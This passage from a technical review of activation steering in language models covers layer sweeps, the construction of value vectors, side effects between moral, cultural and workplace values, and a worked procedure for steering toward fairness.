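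The flattening could also come from a bias towards the digits 4 and 5. When steered towards loyalty, Gemma gave every foundation an average rating between 4.5 and 5.1, which is what such a bias would produce. The researchers checked for this in the unsteered models by reversing the rating scale, but they didn't repeat the check with steering.

The researchers tried only layer 15, which lies 36% to 54% of the way through, depending on the model. Layer 15 may have been a poor choice in some models, but it isn't obviously wrong, because several of the steering layers that Yu and colleagues list for instruction-tuned models are at similar depths.

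Using a single pair could easily explain the lack of selectivity. Loyalty and betrayal also differ in emotional tone and general goodness, and a single pair's difference reflects its particular wording. If every pair's difference contained a shared loyalty component of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 3, loyalty would make up 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the squared length of one pair's difference. If the unrelated components were independent, averaging 100 pairs would shrink them to a length of about 0.3 and raise loyalty's share to about 92%. Averaging would not remove a difference in tone shared by all the pairs.

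Finally, loyalty, authority and purity may really be linked in the model. Among the 1,282 Norwegians who answered the questionnaire, the three foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. A model trained on human writing might well have learned the same association, in which case a better vector would still raise all three.

The design can't separate these explanations, because the three models that passed the attention check all received the same layer number, multiplier and number of pairs. Testing smaller multipliers, other layers, vectors built from 100 pairs and random vectors of equal length would separate them. If a vector built from 100 pairs and applied with a small multiplier still raised loyalty, authority and purity together at every layer, entanglement would be the best explanation.

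The questionnaire can detect large changes. When Andersen and Dichas prompted Gemma to answer as someone who values either care and fairness or loyalty and tradition, the average scores for these two clusters of values differed by a combined 32.6 points between the personas. Their measure of similarity to the average Norwegian is a less reliable sign of success. Steering Gemma towards betrayal cut its squared distance from that average from 5.42 to 1.87, mainly by lowering its unusually high scores for care and fairness.

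### Layer searches for cultural and workplace values

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, searched for the layers at which to steer cultural values. They used two scales on which sociologists compare countries, one from traditional to secular values and one from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate everyday dilemmas with two options and selected 600 by hand. They used half of these to build vectors and choose layers. To choose the layers, they added 0.2 times each layer's vector at that layer and kept the four layers with the strongest and most consistent effects. They reported results on the other 300 dilemmas.

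| Model | Layers in total | Chosen layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 16–19 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 12–15 | 0.35–0.44 |

Steering in the opposite direction reversed the shift, unlike in the Norwegian study. But moving a model along one scale also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 times as much. Dang and colleagues note that the scales are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474. If countries vary equally on both scales, that correlation predicts a side effect of only about 0.47, so the scales seem more tightly linked in the models than in national averages.

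In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared layers for steering 21 workplace values, such as integrity and innovation, in three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They applied vectors of equal length at six relative depths from 0.35 to 0.78. Later layers generally made it easier to predict which values a scenario involved, but they weren't necessarily better for steering.

Their sweep also shows the risk of choosing a layer on too little data. They picked the best layer and strength on 100 scenarios and tested that choice on 800 others. In Mistral-7B, steering reduced the share of test scenarios in which the model complied with every relevant value from 63.9% to 54.0%. The other two models also did worse with steering. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy gave better results in all three models, although the two procedures also differed in how they chose the strength.

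### Side effects between values

A deeper problem was that those 21 vectors were nearly the same. Mittal and colleagues had built them from responses that either followed all of a scenario's values or violated all of them, so each vector in effect represented good behaviour in general rather than a specific value. The vectors for different values had average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94.

They then changed the contrast so that one prompt listed all the relevant values and the other left one out. They kept a pair of responses only if compliance with the omitted value changed while both responses still followed at least half of the others. In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, this cut the average absolute similarity between vectors to about 0.1. Although the vectors were more distinct, they still didn't control the values separately. In both models, steering towards a value slightly lowered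 compliance with it on average, and in Phi-3.5-mini the intended gain was less than half the average change in the other values.

Steering towards one value can be expected to have some side effects on others. Schwartz's theory arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values, such as caring and tolerance, close together and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, far apart. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered towards each of 20 such values and measured the effect on the other 19. With vectors built from average differences, steering tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, as the theory predicts. Vectors optimised directly to produce the right answers often worked about as well on the target value, but their side effects showed little of this pattern.

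Before comparing the side effects with the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each steering vector's average effect and each tested value's average gain. This isolates the relationship between each pair of values, but it also hides any increase that a vector causes across all values. If steering towards tolerance raised all 19 other values by 10 points, the adjusted table would show no side effects. The unadjusted changes are therefore also worth checking before using a steering vector.

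Neither this study nor *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a sweep of steering layers for Schwartz values. Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where positive and negative examples separated best, and the other study used layers 15 to 21 in both of its models.

### A worked procedure: concern for fairness

Suppose a company's assistant helps managers divide pay, shifts and credit, and the company wants it to show more concern for fairness. Before comparing layers, the company should choose a behaviour that someone can observe in a reply, such as pointing out an unfair division when the manager hasn't asked about it. It should then measure how often the model does this for unfair divisions and how often it wrongly objects to fair ones. Without a definite behaviour to measure, the company may choose the layer that is best for changing a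 questionnaire rating, or for making the assistant complain about everything.

Next, build situations in which no single sentence reveals the answer:

| | Maria split the pay equally | Maria gave Tom all the pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tom and Ana did equal work | fair | unfair |
| Tom did all the work | unfair | fair |

Every word appears equally often in fair and unfair situations, so the accuracy of a logistic regression on word counts should stay near 0.5. If the pairs instead contrast "shared" with "cheated", the reading curve will mostly show where the model stores vocabulary.

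These situations are useful for reading but a poor source for the steering vector. A vector from unfair to fair situations may represent how fair the division is, not how much weight the model gives to fairness. Adding it could make the assistant classify an unfair split as fair and object less, while subtracting it could make the assistant classify every split as unfair, much as Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made models label a harmless request harmful. The steering vector should come from replies to the same unfair request, some of which raise the problem and some of which don't. Mittal's method of leaving one value out of the prompt is a good way to get these replies, preferably with a stricter check that the other values stay the same, since without it the result could be another vector for general good behaviour.

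The next step is to train a probe at every layer on the last token of the request and test it on topics it hasn't seen, such as prizes and household chores after training on pay and shifts. Plotting its accuracy against the word-count score and the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained copy of the model shows roughly where the model has combined the work done with the pay received. This is a guide to where to search closely, because the layer where the probe is most accurate may have little influence on the reply. Without this step, a failed sweep is hard to interpret, since the model may never have recognised the unfairness.

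The sweep should use a new vector computed at each layer and added at the same relative strength at every layer. Otherwise, a layer could rank highest simply because the push there was largest. In a 32-layer model, testing 15 layers at three strengths in both directions takes 90 settings, or 9,000 replies with 100 requests per setting.

It's easy to mistake general disruption for control. Testing random vectors of the same length at every layer helps tell them apart, as does comparing opposite pushes to separate the effect they share from the effect that depends on direction, as with Gemma's scores. If no single layer has much effect, it's worth trying several neighbouring layers together, as Bigelow and colleagues did when their single-layer edit faded. Dividing the total strength among the layers keeps the comparison fair. When a full sweep takes too much compute, testing a shortlist of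 three layers, as Hundia and colleagues did, is a reasonable substitute.

Researchers should choose the layer and strength on one set of requests and report the effect on another. Suppose they test 15 layers that all work equally well, with a true success rate of 50%. With 100 requests per layer, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best layer will on average look almost 9 points better than it is. A layer in the middle of a run of good ones is a safer choice than an isolated peak. The test should also include several wordings of each request. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing alone changed an average of 11% to 23% of three models' decisions, depending on the model and on what was reworded.

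The last check is for side effects. It should cover care, loyalty, authority and honesty, each on its own scenarios, along with general knowledge, fluency and both kinds of refusal error. Researchers should write down the changes they expect beforehand. Caring more about fairness might involve less enthusiasm for personal power, but it shouldn't make a model worse at arithmetic. Dang's steering lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, which the cultural scores alone would not have shown.

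A plain instruction may work just as well, so it is also worth testing. Mittal and colleagues compared their vectors with a prompt that listed the relevant values and asked the model to follow them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model complied with every relevant value.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
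| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

In Qwen and Mistral, the prompt had a larger effect than the vector, and the gain from combining them wasn't statistically significant. In Phi, the combination was clearly better than the prompt alone, but only when steering was applied at layer 16. Steering didn't help at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate.
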